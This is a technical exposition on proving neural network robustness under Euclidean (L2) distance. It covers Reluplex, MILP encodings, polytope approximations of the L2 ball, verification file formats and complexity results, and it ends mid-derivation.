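# Verifying neural network robustness under the Euclidean norm and other non-linear distances

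## The verification question and the shape of the allowed inputs

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set. Most of the work concerns robustness. A change too small for a person to notice is often enough to make an image classifier mislabel a photograph, and researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Testing can find these examples but cannot rule them out, because it samples only a few of the infinitely many images close to a given one. A robustness certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input.

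Many verification tools measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel. This works well for them because the allowed images then form a box with flat sides. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line length, gives a ball, and tools that work with linear constraints have trouble with round sets. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists verification that is both tight and scalable under this distance as an open challenge.

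### The classifier and its margin

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each coordinate of the result. The usual choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit that applies the function is called a neuron. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

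Suppose the network classifies an input x̂ correctly, as class c. For a rival class j, the margin at an input x is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival:

m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The answer stays correct as long as every margin is positive. Now choose a way to measure distance and a radius ρ. The network is robust at x̂ if all its margins are positive at every input within distance ρ of x̂. Nobody can check those inputs one at a time, but it is enough to know the worst of them:

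minimise m_j(x) over all x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ρ

A ten-class problem needs nine such minimisations, one per rival class. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put a wide range of verification questions into this form by adding a final layer whose single output is the quantity to keep positive. If the minimum is positive, the property holds throughout the set, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

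Since only the sign of the minimum margin matters, a verifier can often stop well before finding its exact value. The margin at any allowed input is an upper bound on the minimum, so a single input with a negative margin refutes robustness. Proving robustness requires a positive lower bound, which usually comes from a relaxation, an easier minimisation over a larger set that contains the original one. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum, so if the margin is positive over the larger set, it is also positive over the original.

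The same question has a geometric form. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, and the network is robust at x̂ out to the distance of the nearest boundary point. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* that, for any continuous classifier, one can find this distance by measuring how far x̂ is from a tie between the correct class and each rival, ignoring the other classes, and taking the smallest result. This works because if a third class has already overtaken the correct one at the nearest tie, the path from x̂ to that point must have crossed a closer tie with the third class. The minimum margin determines whether a particular ρ is safe, and the distance to the boundary gives the largest safe ρ.

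### Three balls

The set of inputs within distance ρ of x̂ is called a ball, whichever distance is used. Of the three common distances, only the Euclidean distance gives a round ball. The balls are easy to draw when the input has two coordinates.

L∞ distance is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. In two dimensions, its ball of radius ρ is a square with sides parallel to the axes and ρ from the centre. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, and its ball is a diamond with its four corners on the axes, each ρ from the centre. L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and its ball is a disc. For the same ρ, all three shapes meet at the diamond's corners. The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so a proof that covers the square also covers the other two.

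Linear inequalities describe the square and the diamond completely. In n dimensions the L∞ ball needs two per coordinate:

−ρ ≤ x_i − x̂_i ≤ ρ

The diamond needs one inequality for each of its four sides, ±(x1 − x̂1) ± (x2 − x̂2) ≤ ρ, with every combination of signs. In n dimensions that makes 2ⁿ inequalities, too many to be practical for an image. A standard alternative adds a helper variable t_i for each coordinate, with t_i ≥ x_i − x̂_i and t_i ≥ −(x_i − x̂_i), and requires the t_i to sum to at most ρ. This takes 2n + 1 linear inequalities. Both balls are polytopes, bounded sets with finitely many flat faces.

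The L2 ball needs only one inequality, but a quadratic one:

(x1 − x̂1)² + … + (xn − x̂n)² ≤ ρ²

No finite list of linear inequalities can describe the Euclidean ball exactly, because the ball's surface curves everywhere and a finite list produces flat faces. This is particularly awkward for ReLU networks, which become affine functions of their input (linear plus a constant) once we fix which neurons are on and which are off. Some exact verifiers search through these on/off patterns with a linear solver, and the ball is the only constraint that such a solver cannot represent exactly.

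An obvious repair is to enclose the ball in the smallest box that contains it, which is the L∞ ball with the same ρ, and to verify the box. The proof remains valid, but it has to cover the corners. A corner differs from x̂ by ρ in every coordinate, so its Euclidean distance from x̂ is

√(ρ² + … + ρ²) = √n · ρ

In two dimensions, the corners of the box around a ball are 1.41 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For MNIST handwritten digits, which are 28 by 28 greyscale images with 784 coordinates, the ratio is 28. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 by 32 images with three colour values per pixel and therefore 3,072 coordinates, it is about 55. The ball also fills less of the box as the dimension grows, from 79% in two dimensions to about 0.25% in ten.

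*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests five of its six CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 radius of 24/255. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, this radius lets an attacker move one colour value by 24 steps, or all 3,072 of them by less than half a step each. The enclosing box lets all 3,072 move by 24 steps at the same time, so a verifier that works over the box has to prove the network robust against a far stronger attacker.

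### A network small enough to solve by hand

A small example makes the cost exact. Take a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). The output layer gives each of them a weight of −1 and adds a bias of 1. At least one of ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1) is zero, and together they sum to |x1|. The same goes for x2, so the output is

1 − |x1| − |x2|

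Let this output be the margin over one other class, and let x̂ be the origin, where the margin is 1. The decision boundary is the diamond |x1| + |x2| = 1.

Over the L2 ball, (|x1| + |x2|)² ≤ 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2ρ², so |x1| + |x2| is at most √2·ρ. It reaches that value when the attacker splits the change equally between the two inputs. The minimum margin is therefore 1 − √2·ρ, which is positive when ρ is below 1/√2, about 0.707. This threshold equals the distance from the origin to the nearest points on the diamond, one of which is (0.5, 0.5).

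The attacker can change both inputs by the full ρ over the enclosing box, so the minimum drops to 1 − 2ρ. A proof over the box works only for ρ up to 0.5.

| Allowed set | A worst input | Minimum margin | Positive for ρ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | (ρ, 0) | 1 − ρ | 1 |
| L2 ball | (ρ/√2, ρ/√2) | 1 − √2ρ | 0.707 |
| L∞ ball, which is also the box around the L2 ball | (ρ, ρ) | 1 − 2ρ | 0.5 |

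The box loses a factor of √2 here, the full √n for n = 2. With n inputs and margin 1 − |x1| − … − |xn|, the same network has an exact L2 radius of 1/√n and a box radius of 1/n. For 784 inputs, the exact radius is 0.036 and the box radius is 0.0013. This is an unfavourable case, though. If the margin were 1 − |x1|, the worst input would lie on an axis, where the ball and box touch, and the box would give the exact radius. The loss depends on how many coordinates an attacker would want to change together, and for a trained network one has to measure it.

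### What a failed proof means

With ρ = 0.6, the true minimum margin of the worked network is about 0.15, so the network is robust. The box gives a margin of −0.2 at the corner (0.6, 0.6), and the proof fails. But that corner is outside the ball, 0.85 from the origin, and an attacker limited to 0.6 cannot use it.

A sound verifier never certifies an input that is not robust. A complete verifier also settles every case if it has enough time, so when it declines to certify an input, an adversarial example exists. The box method is sound but, as the example shows, not complete for the L2 ball. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), sorts methods first by whether they are complete. It then separates deterministic methods from probabilistic ones, which keep the chance of a wrong certificate below a small preset level such as 0.1%. Papers differ in what they call a robust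 input that goes uncertified. *SoK* calls it a false negative because it treats certification as the positive outcome. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) count the alarm raised by a failure to certify as the positive outcome, so they call it a false positive.

Researchers use incomplete methods because complete verification can take too long. Yuan and colleagues point out that a procedure for verifying networks of this kind can be both sound and complete because the networks contain no loops, while this is impossible for programs in general. However, complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Li and colleagues report that exact methods do not scale and that the methods that do scale prove too little. Relaxations belong to the second group. One common measure of how much a method proves at a given input is its certified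 radius, the largest ρ at which it can still show that the margin is positive. For the worked network under L2 distance, the box method has a certified radius of 0.5, while a complete method would reach any radius below 0.707, the limit for any sound deterministic method.

Across a test set, the corresponding measure is verified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a fixed radius. This share can be low because the network is fragile or because the verifier is weak, and an attack search helps distinguish the two. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that lower the margin and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Each success is a real adversarial example, so no sound verifier can certify that input. The share of inputs that the network classifies correctly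 and for which the search finds no attack is therefore an upper bound on verified accuracy. The bound may be loose because the search can miss attacks.

*SDP-CROWN*, by Chiu and colleagues, compares verifiers on the first 200 CIFAR-10 test images with a radius of 8/255. On the largest CIFAR-10 network tested, 145 images (72.5%) kept their correct label under the PGD attack. The weakest verifier run on this network proved 5 images robust (2.5%), and the strongest proved 127 (63.5%). The network and the ball were the same, so this difference comes entirely from the verifiers. The remaining 18 of the 145 images are undecided, because PGD did not change their label and none of these verifiers proved them robust.

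### Why the Euclidean ball is worth the trouble

Under L∞ distance, the coordinates are independent, so an attacker who changes one pixel by the full ρ can still change every other pixel by the full ρ. Under L2 distance, the squared changes can sum to at most ρ², so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. Chiu and colleagues call this coupling, and they treat the L2 ball as the classic test of whether a verifier can keep track of it. A method that bounds each neuron separately cannot represent this coupling.

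That makes L2 a good benchmark, but it does not show that anyone needs the certificates. The case for needing them is rather weak for raw pixels, because no simple pixel distance matches what people regard as a small change. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face that turns five degrees away from the camera. People still see the same face, but the pixels can change a great deal. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) makes the same point about colour shifts and lighting adjustments. Making the pixel ball bigger does not help much, because it then includes images that could never occur. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) shows this with two views of one head. Any convex set that contains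 both views also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is a nonsensical blur.

The better argument for L2 comes from generative models. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. If the generator is well trained, small changes to the latent vector produce plausible changes in the image. Wong and Kolter (2020) use this in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* to define the allowed inputs. They train a generator g, which takes an image x and a latent vector z, on pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other. The allowed variations of x are then the images g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. One of their datasets consists of real scenes photographed under different lighting, so a single latent ball represents a range of lighting conditions that would be hard to write down as a formula.

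Their construction uses a Euclidean ball because their model assumes that latent vectors follow a normal distribution. After rescaling, the probability density of a latent vector depends only on its Euclidean length, so an L2 ball around the centre contains the most probable variations, whereas a box would add improbable ones at its corners. The generator followed by the classifier is one longer network, and the verifier must again check whether its margin stays positive over an L2 ball. Generators can also be attacked. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) concerns models that compress an image and rebuild it. A moderate change to the input can push the rebuilt image towards one of the attacker's choosing, and the paper's experiments limit that change by L2 length.

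The strength of this argument is less clear. L2 is a natural choice in a latent space, but some researchers use other sets. Mirman and colleagues verify a line segment between two latent vectors, and Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, use an L∞ ball, which their linear-programming verifier can handle directly. The *SDP-CROWN* experiments use balls around the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images themselves, although latent-space changes are part of that paper's motivation. A latent certificate also depends on the quality of the generator. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that if a generator cannot reproduce some variation, such as a change of pose, the classifier may wrongly appear insensitive to it, because the verified set contains no images with that change.

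## A linear solver at work: Reluplex and the L1, L∞ and L2 distances

The simplex method takes a list of linear equations and inequalities and either finds a point that satisfies all of them or proves that none exists. It cannot handle a ReLU on its own, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended it to do so and verified networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Following their algorithm step by step shows where the round L2 ball is a problem.

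### How Reluplex decides a query

To check robustness, Reluplex searches for an allowed input whose margin is zero or negative, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, b for the ReLU's input and f for its output. The weights and biases become linear equations that link one layer's f variables to the next layer's b variables. The limits on the inputs and on the margin become lower and upper bounds. Only the rule f = max(0, b) is not linear, and Reluplex ignores it at first.

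The simplex part keeps a current value for every variable, and some of these values may temporarily violate their bounds. It arranges the equations in a table where each row writes one variable as a weighted sum of others, with fixed weights. An update changes a variable on the right-hand side, and the variables on the left change in proportion. A left-hand variable can be updated directly only after a pivot swaps it with a right-hand one. If a left-hand variable is out of bounds and no right-hand variable can move in a direction that would help, its row proves that the constraints contradict each other.

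Once all the bounds hold, Reluplex looks for neurons that violate f = max(0, b) and repairs them by changing either b or f so that the equation holds. A repair can push another variable out of bounds, in which case the simplex moves resume. After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0. In the first case f = b and in the second f = 0, so the neuron is linear in both.

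In a small example from Katz and colleagues, one input x feeds two ReLUs. Their inputs are b1 = x and b2 = −x, their outputs are f1 and f2, and the network's output is y = f1 + f2. The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. This breaks the lower bound on y, so the solver raises y to 0.5.
2. The equation y = f1 + f2 no longer balances, and the solver raises f1 to 0.5.
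3. Now f1 = 0.5 but b1 = 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. The solver repairs the pair by raising b1 to 0.5.
4. The equation b1 = x no longer balances, and the solver raises x to 0.5.
5. The equation b2 = −x then requires b2 = −0.5. The value f2 = 0 is already correct for that input, so everything holds and x = 0.5 is the answer.

No split was necessary here, but proofs that no solution exists usually need some. For example, in the worked network, whose margin is 1 − |x1| − |x2|, each of the four ReLUs outputs between 0 and 0.4 over the box of radius 0.4. Bounding the neurons separately therefore allows a margin as low as 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Splitting on the sign of x1 switches off either ReLU(x1) or ReLU(−x1), which raises the bound to −0.2. Splitting on the sign of x2 as well raises it to 0.2, which rules out a margin of zero or less. The proof needs only four cases, although four ReLUs have 16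 on/off patterns in principle.

In larger networks too, a split tightens the bounds on other neurons and often fixes them as active or inactive. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest, although the worst case is still 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns.

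Newer tools check the ACAS Xu properties much faster than Reluplex did in these experiments. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property on 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. The field's annual competition still uses the same ten properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

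### The mixed-integer encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is the other standard way to combine linear constraints with on/off choices. A MILP solver minimises a linear function while some variables may take only whole-number values. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output h, and z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. This is an unstable neuron, because it can be on or off within the allowed set. The encoding gives it one binary variable a and four inequalities:

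h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A neuron that is always on or always off needs no binary variable, so computing tight bounds l and u first can reduce the number of binary variables.

The solver begins with a relaxation in which a can be any number between 0 and 1. For the worked network over a box of radius ρ, this limits ReLU(x1) to at most (ρ + x1)/2 and ReLU(−x1) to at most (ρ − x1)/2. Their sum is at most ρ, and the same holds for x2, so the margin is at least 1 − 2ρ. This is the exact minimum over the box, which the solver finds without branching. Over the L1 ball, the relaxation still gives 1 − 2ρ, but the true minimum is 1 − ρ. The solver then has to branch on the signs of x1 and x2. The network is linear in each branch, so the result is exact.

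Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple ACAS Xu queries with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi quickly solved the three where it could avoid case splits and timed out on the other five. This is weak evidence against MILP today, because MILP's performance depends heavily on the bounds l and u. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, with tight bounds from another method.

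### Finding the nearest adversarial example

A verifier that checks whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius can also be used to measure the distance to the nearest one. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this by binary search in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They took an upper limit on the distance from an adversarial example found by an attack, then used Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed. Each check narrowed the range, until its width fell below 0.001.

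Their network had about 20,000 weights, fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy on MNIST. They took 10 images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, which made 90 runs per distance. They then repeated the runs on a copy of the network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images). The starting points came from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based search.

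| Network | Distance | Runs finished | Attack's mean distance | Mean of proved minimum | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last three columns cover finished runs only. Carlini and colleagues disregard the 34.9% figure because it comes from six runs. Elsewhere the attack came fairly close to the true minimum on average, although in many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. The finished runs may be the easier ones, so the averages could have been different if all 90 had finished.

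On the 35 L∞ runs that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. Because these are proved minimums, no future attack can overturn that result for those images. In seven of the 35 runs, though, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the adversarially trained network was so much easier to verify.

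The study's scale is typical of 2017. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, given 100 seconds per problem.

### From absolute values to squares

The original Reluplex program supported only L∞ distance, which needs nothing more than a lower and an upper bound on each pixel. Carlini and colleagues added L1 distance without changing the program, by writing the absolute value with a ReLU:

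|x| = max(x, −x) = ReLU(2x) − x

For x = 3 this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. It adds one ReLU per pixel, so an MNIST image needs 784 extra ReLUs, while the network has fewer than 100. The L1 searches also started from larger distances. At the average starting distance over all 90 runs on the standard network, halving the range down to 0.001 takes about 13 queries for L1 and 6 for L∞.

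The extra ReLUs were avoidable in principle, since the helper variables t_i from the previous section can encode the ball with linear inequalities alone. Linear inequalities are enough because the ball needs only an upper bound on each absolute value. Carlini and colleagues do not compare the two encodings, so it is unclear how much time the helper variables would have saved.

They ran no L2 experiments, even though the Carlini–Wagner attack was originally designed for L2. No identity like the one above exists for x², because a formula built from finitely many additions, multiplications by constants and ReLUs has a graph made of finitely many straight pieces, while the graph of x² curves everywhere. Adding helper variables and case splits does not help. Finitely many linear equations and inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe a semilinear set, which is a finite union of flat-sided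 pieces. The set remains semilinear when the helper variables are dropped, so it cannot be a disc.

Each row of the simplex table needs fixed weights, which a sum of squares does not have. Suppose one added a row for s = x1² + x2². Raising x1 by 0.1 would increase s by 0.01 if x1 was 0, but by 0.11 if x1 was 0.5. The solver could not update s by multiplying the change in x1 by a fixed weight, and its test for a contradiction would no longer prove anything, because it relies on the same weights.

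The rest of the method still works. With ρ = 0.6, the example network splits into the same four cases, and the first has the constraints x1, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1² + x2² ≤ 0.36. Only the last constraint is nonlinear, and a solver that accepts quadratic constraints can handle it directly.

### Replacing the ball with a polytope

A linear solver can still prove something about the ball by checking a polytope in its place. If the polytope contains the ball, as the enclosing box does, a proof for the polytope also holds for the ball, but a counterexample may lie outside the ball. If the polytope is inside the ball, every counterexample is genuine, but a proof leaves part of the ball unchecked.

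The simplest linear region containing the L2 ball is a box, whose corners lie √n times the ball's radius from its centre. Adding an L1 constraint tightens this region with little extra computation. Every point of the L2 ball satisfies |x1 − x̂1| + … + |xn − x̂n| ≤ √n·ρ, so the intersection of the box with this larger L1 ball still contains the whole L2 ball. The farthest point of the intersection is about the fourth root of n times the radius from the centre, which for MNIST reduces the factor from 28 to 5.3. In the worked network this gives the exact certified radius of 0.707, but only because the added faces happen to be perpendicular to the attacker's best directions.

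Adding more faces works well in two dimensions. The corners of a regular 32-sided polygon around a disc are only 0.5% farther from the centre than the disc's edge. But the number of faces needed grows exponentially with the dimension n. If every point of the polytope must lie within distance R·ρ of the centre, the faces must together cut off the whole sphere of radius R·ρ. A face that leaves the ball of radius ρ intact cuts off at most a fraction e^(−n/(2R²)) of that sphere, so the polytope needs at least e^(n/(2R²)) faces. For 784 inputs, this is more than 10⁴² faces for R = 2 and more than 10¹⁴⁰ for R = 1.1.

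A proof may not need most of these faces, and the solver can add them as it goes. In the first case above, with ρ = 0.6, a solver that starts from the box might return (0.6, 0.4), a false counterexample because it is 0.72 from the origin. The flat face that touches the ball in that direction is 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 ≤ 0.433. Every point of the box with x1 + x2 ≥ 1 has 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 ≥ 0.48, so adding this one face completes the proof for that case. With hundreds of inputs, the solver may need a great many such rounds.

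Helper variables offer a better way out, as they did for the L1 ball. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2001), in *On Polyhedral Approximations of the Second-Order Cone*, found a similar trick for the Euclidean ball. In two dimensions it folds the disc like a paper snowflake. Taking absolute values folds the disc into a quarter. Turning the quarter by 45 degrees and taking another absolute value folds it into an eighth, and each further turn and fold halves the wedge. One straight edge across the last thin wedge replaces the arc, and unfolding copies that edge all the way round. With angles θ_j = π/2^(j+1) and k turns, the constraints are:

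p_0 ≥ |x1|,  q_0 ≥ |x2|

p_j = cos θ_j · p_(j−1) + sin θ_j · q_(j−1),  for j = 1, …, k

q_j ≥ |cos θ_j · q_(j−1) − sin θ_j · p_(j−1)|,  for j = 1, …, k

p_k ≤ ρ,  q_k ≤ tan θ_k · p_k

All of these are linear once each absolute value becomes two inequalities. Each turn adds two variables and doubles the number of sides, so k = 4 gives 32 sides. For more than two inputs, the method pairs up the coordinates, bounds the length of each pair, and repeats this with the resulting lengths until only one remains. With 784 inputs there are 783 pairs in ten rounds. Using four turns per pair adds about 8,600 variables and 14,000 linear constraints, and the resulting set extends at most 5% beyond the ball. Using eight turns per pair less than doubles the number of variables and constraints and cuts the excess to about 0.02%.

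| Set given to the linear solver | Certified radius, worked network | Farthest point, 2 inputs | Farthest point, 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.5 | 1.41ρ | 28ρ |
| Box with the added L1 constraint | 0.707 | 1.08ρ | 5.3ρ |
| Ben-Tal–Nemirovski, four turns | 0.704 | 1.005ρ | at most 1.05ρ |

A proof over the lifted set also holds for the ball. If the query is run again with ρ reduced by 5%, the whole set lies inside the original ball, so any counterexample from that run is genuine. A complete linear verifier could therefore settle every L2 query except those where the distance to the nearest adversarial example is within a few percent of ρ. However, each linear program would be larger, and the solver may have to solve thousands of them.

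It is unclear whether any verifier has used this construction. None of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report mentions it, but those descriptions are short, and entrants have little reason to try it in the competition.

### What current tools and file formats accept

Most tools read their queries in a shared format, VNN-LIB, which states the constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Sources disagree about which arithmetic version 1.0 allows. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) places it within linear real arithmetic, which rules out squares. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) say that both versions have the same arithmetic operations, including multiplication. Ladner and colleagues list non-linear operations among the features that version 2.0 added. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and different tools accepted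 different variants of it, which may explain the disagreement.

The grammar of version 2.0 does allow products of variables. The L2 ball of radius 0.6 for the worked network therefore fits on one line:

`(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 0.36))`

A tool does not have to accept that line. Roy and colleagues describe a command-line interface that lets a tool declare what it supports, and they name non-linear arithmetic as a feature developers may leave out. Several tools would have to change their basic representation to use the constraint exactly. For instance, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes, and nnenum relies on a linear-programming solver. Linear bound propagation, the core of α,β-CROWN, can use an L2 ball directly.

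A linear format can also express the Euclidean ball if the network itself computes the distance. The input set is the box enclosing the ball, an extra network output computes the squared distance from x̂, and any counterexample must keep that output at or below ρ². The tool must then handle squaring inside the network. The competition already contains similar constructions. The SAT ReLU benchmark has a second output that rejects unwanted inputs, and ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark, moves quadratic and trigonometric constraints into the network because the format could not express the trigonometric ones.

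Competition results provide little evidence of how well tools handle L2. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2025 edition, which had eight teams and 25 benchmarks and took place before the release of version 2.0. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks, and its report describes 23 of them. Several descriptions specify L∞ distance or boxes, and none mentions an L2 ball. The closest is a benchmark on distribution shifts, where a generator produces altered digits from a ball in its latent space, but the description does not specify which distance defines the ball. One of the seven benchmarks without a description is on adaptive cruise control; it has "non-linear" in its name and exists only in the version 2.0 format.

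## How hard the resulting non-linear systems are

Linear solvers cannot represent the L2 ball exactly. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, remark that Reluplex does not easily generalise beyond L∞ and L1. That may be a limit of one tool, or L2 verification may be harder for any tool. Complexity theory can distinguish the two because it covers all possible algorithms. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, suggests that the problem itself becomes much harder, but this looks too pessimistic for the usual robustness question on ReLU networks.

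### Three kinds of robustness

Wurm defines three properties of a network N at an input x̂, each of which depends on the choice of distance:

- Classification robustness: every input within ρ of x̂ receives the same class as x̂. This is what "robustness" has meant so far.
- Standard robustness: every input within ρ of x̂ has an output vector within δ of N(x̂), with the same type of distance on both sides.
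- Lipschitz robustness: for every input within ρ of x̂, the output changes by at most L times as much as the input.

The example network has one output, 1 − |x1| − |x2|, which equals 1 at the origin. Under L2 distance with ρ = 0.6, classification robustness holds at the origin because the output stays positive at all distances below about 0.707. The output can change by at most √2 · 0.6, about 0.849, so standard robustness holds for δ = 0.85 and fails for δ = 0.84. Lipschitz robustness holds whenever L is at least √2.

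### Refuting robustness with a short proof

A yes/no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Both the proof's length and the checking time must grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has such a proof. Robustness fits naturally in co-NP, since an adversarial example proves that the answer is no. When researchers call ReLU verification NP-complete, they mean the problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists, which is the same question with yes and no swapped. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem.

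There is a catch, though. An adversarial example is a list of real numbers, and these could have infinitely many digits. Wurm's proof for L1 and L∞ therefore uses a different kind of evidence:

1. Someone who claims that the network is not robust names a rival class and states which ReLUs are on and which are off.
2. As with the case splits in Reluplex, this makes every layer affine and adds one linear inequality per ReLU. The rival's score must exceed that of the correct class, and the L1 or L∞ ball adds its own linear inequalities.
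3. The checker solves the resulting linear program, which takes polynomial time. If it has a solution, the claim is true.

Some of the inequalities are strict, which ordinary linear programming does not allow, but the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. For the worked network over the box with ρ = 0.6, the evidence is that ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) are on and the other two are off. The checker then looks for x1 and x2 between 0 and 0.6 with x1 + x2 > 1, and (0.6, 0.6) is a solution.

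The proof covers all three kinds of robustness and any piecewise linear activation. It builds on work on the reachability problem, which asks whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) corrected flaws in the original proof that this problem is NP-complete, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extended the result from ReLUs to all piecewise linear activations. The problem stays NP-hard even if weights and biases can take only three values, namely zero, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number.

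### The gap that Wurm describes

With L2 distance, the system in step 2 contains a quadratic inequality, so step 3 is no longer a linear program. Wurm says the proof fails at this point. The natural class for systems with squares and products is ∃R, the existential theory of the reals. It consists of the problems that can be efficiently translated into asking whether some real numbers x1, …, xn satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. One of the hardest problems in ∃R is the art gallery problem, which asks how few guards can see every point of a gallery with straight walls.

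Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, explain that ∃R contains NP and that every problem in ∃R can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved that NP and ∃R are different, but most researchers think they are, because solutions to polynomial systems seem to have no short description in general. For example, the equation x² = 2 has no rational solution. Whole-number solutions can also be far too long to write down. If x0 = 2 and each further variable is the square of the one before, twenty squarings give a number with over a million binary digits.

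Wurm also proves that verification under other distances is at least as hard as under L1 and L∞. The proof adds a few layers in front of the network that squeeze the larger L2 ball into the L1 ball of the same radius. These layers go through the coordinates in order and shrink each one only as much as needed to keep the running sum of absolute values within the radius. With a radius of 1, the input (0.7, 0.7) becomes (0.7, 0.3), while an input already inside the L1 ball stays the same. (The printed formula has one sign wrong and sends (0.7, −0.7) to (0.7, −1.1) instead of (0.7, −0.3).) The extended network is robust over the L2 ball exactly when the original is robust over the L1 ball, so a verifier for L2 could also solve every L1 problem. A similar construction works for L∞ and for every other p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the coordinate changes. It covers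 classification and standard robustness but not Lipschitz robustness.

This shows that verification under L2 is at least as hard as under L1, but not that it is harder. Wurm nevertheless writes that moving to general p crosses "the presumably large gap in computational complexity between NP and ∃R". That would follow from a proof that L2 verification is at least as hard as every problem in ∃R, but the paper doesn't contain one.

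### Why classification robustness under L2 stays in co-NP

L2 verification of classification robustness for ReLU networks seems to be in co-NP, based on a derivation from standard facts about convex quadratic programs. The derivation is not in Wurm's paper and does not seem to have been published for L2.

As before, fix the activation pattern and the rival class, and count a tie as a misclassification. The misclassified inputs with this pattern form a polytope (possibly an unbounded one), described by linear inequalities with rational coefficients. The coefficients are products of the network's weights, but their length grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Now look for the point x* of the polytope nearest to x̂:

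minimise ‖x − x̂‖² subject to Ax ≤ b

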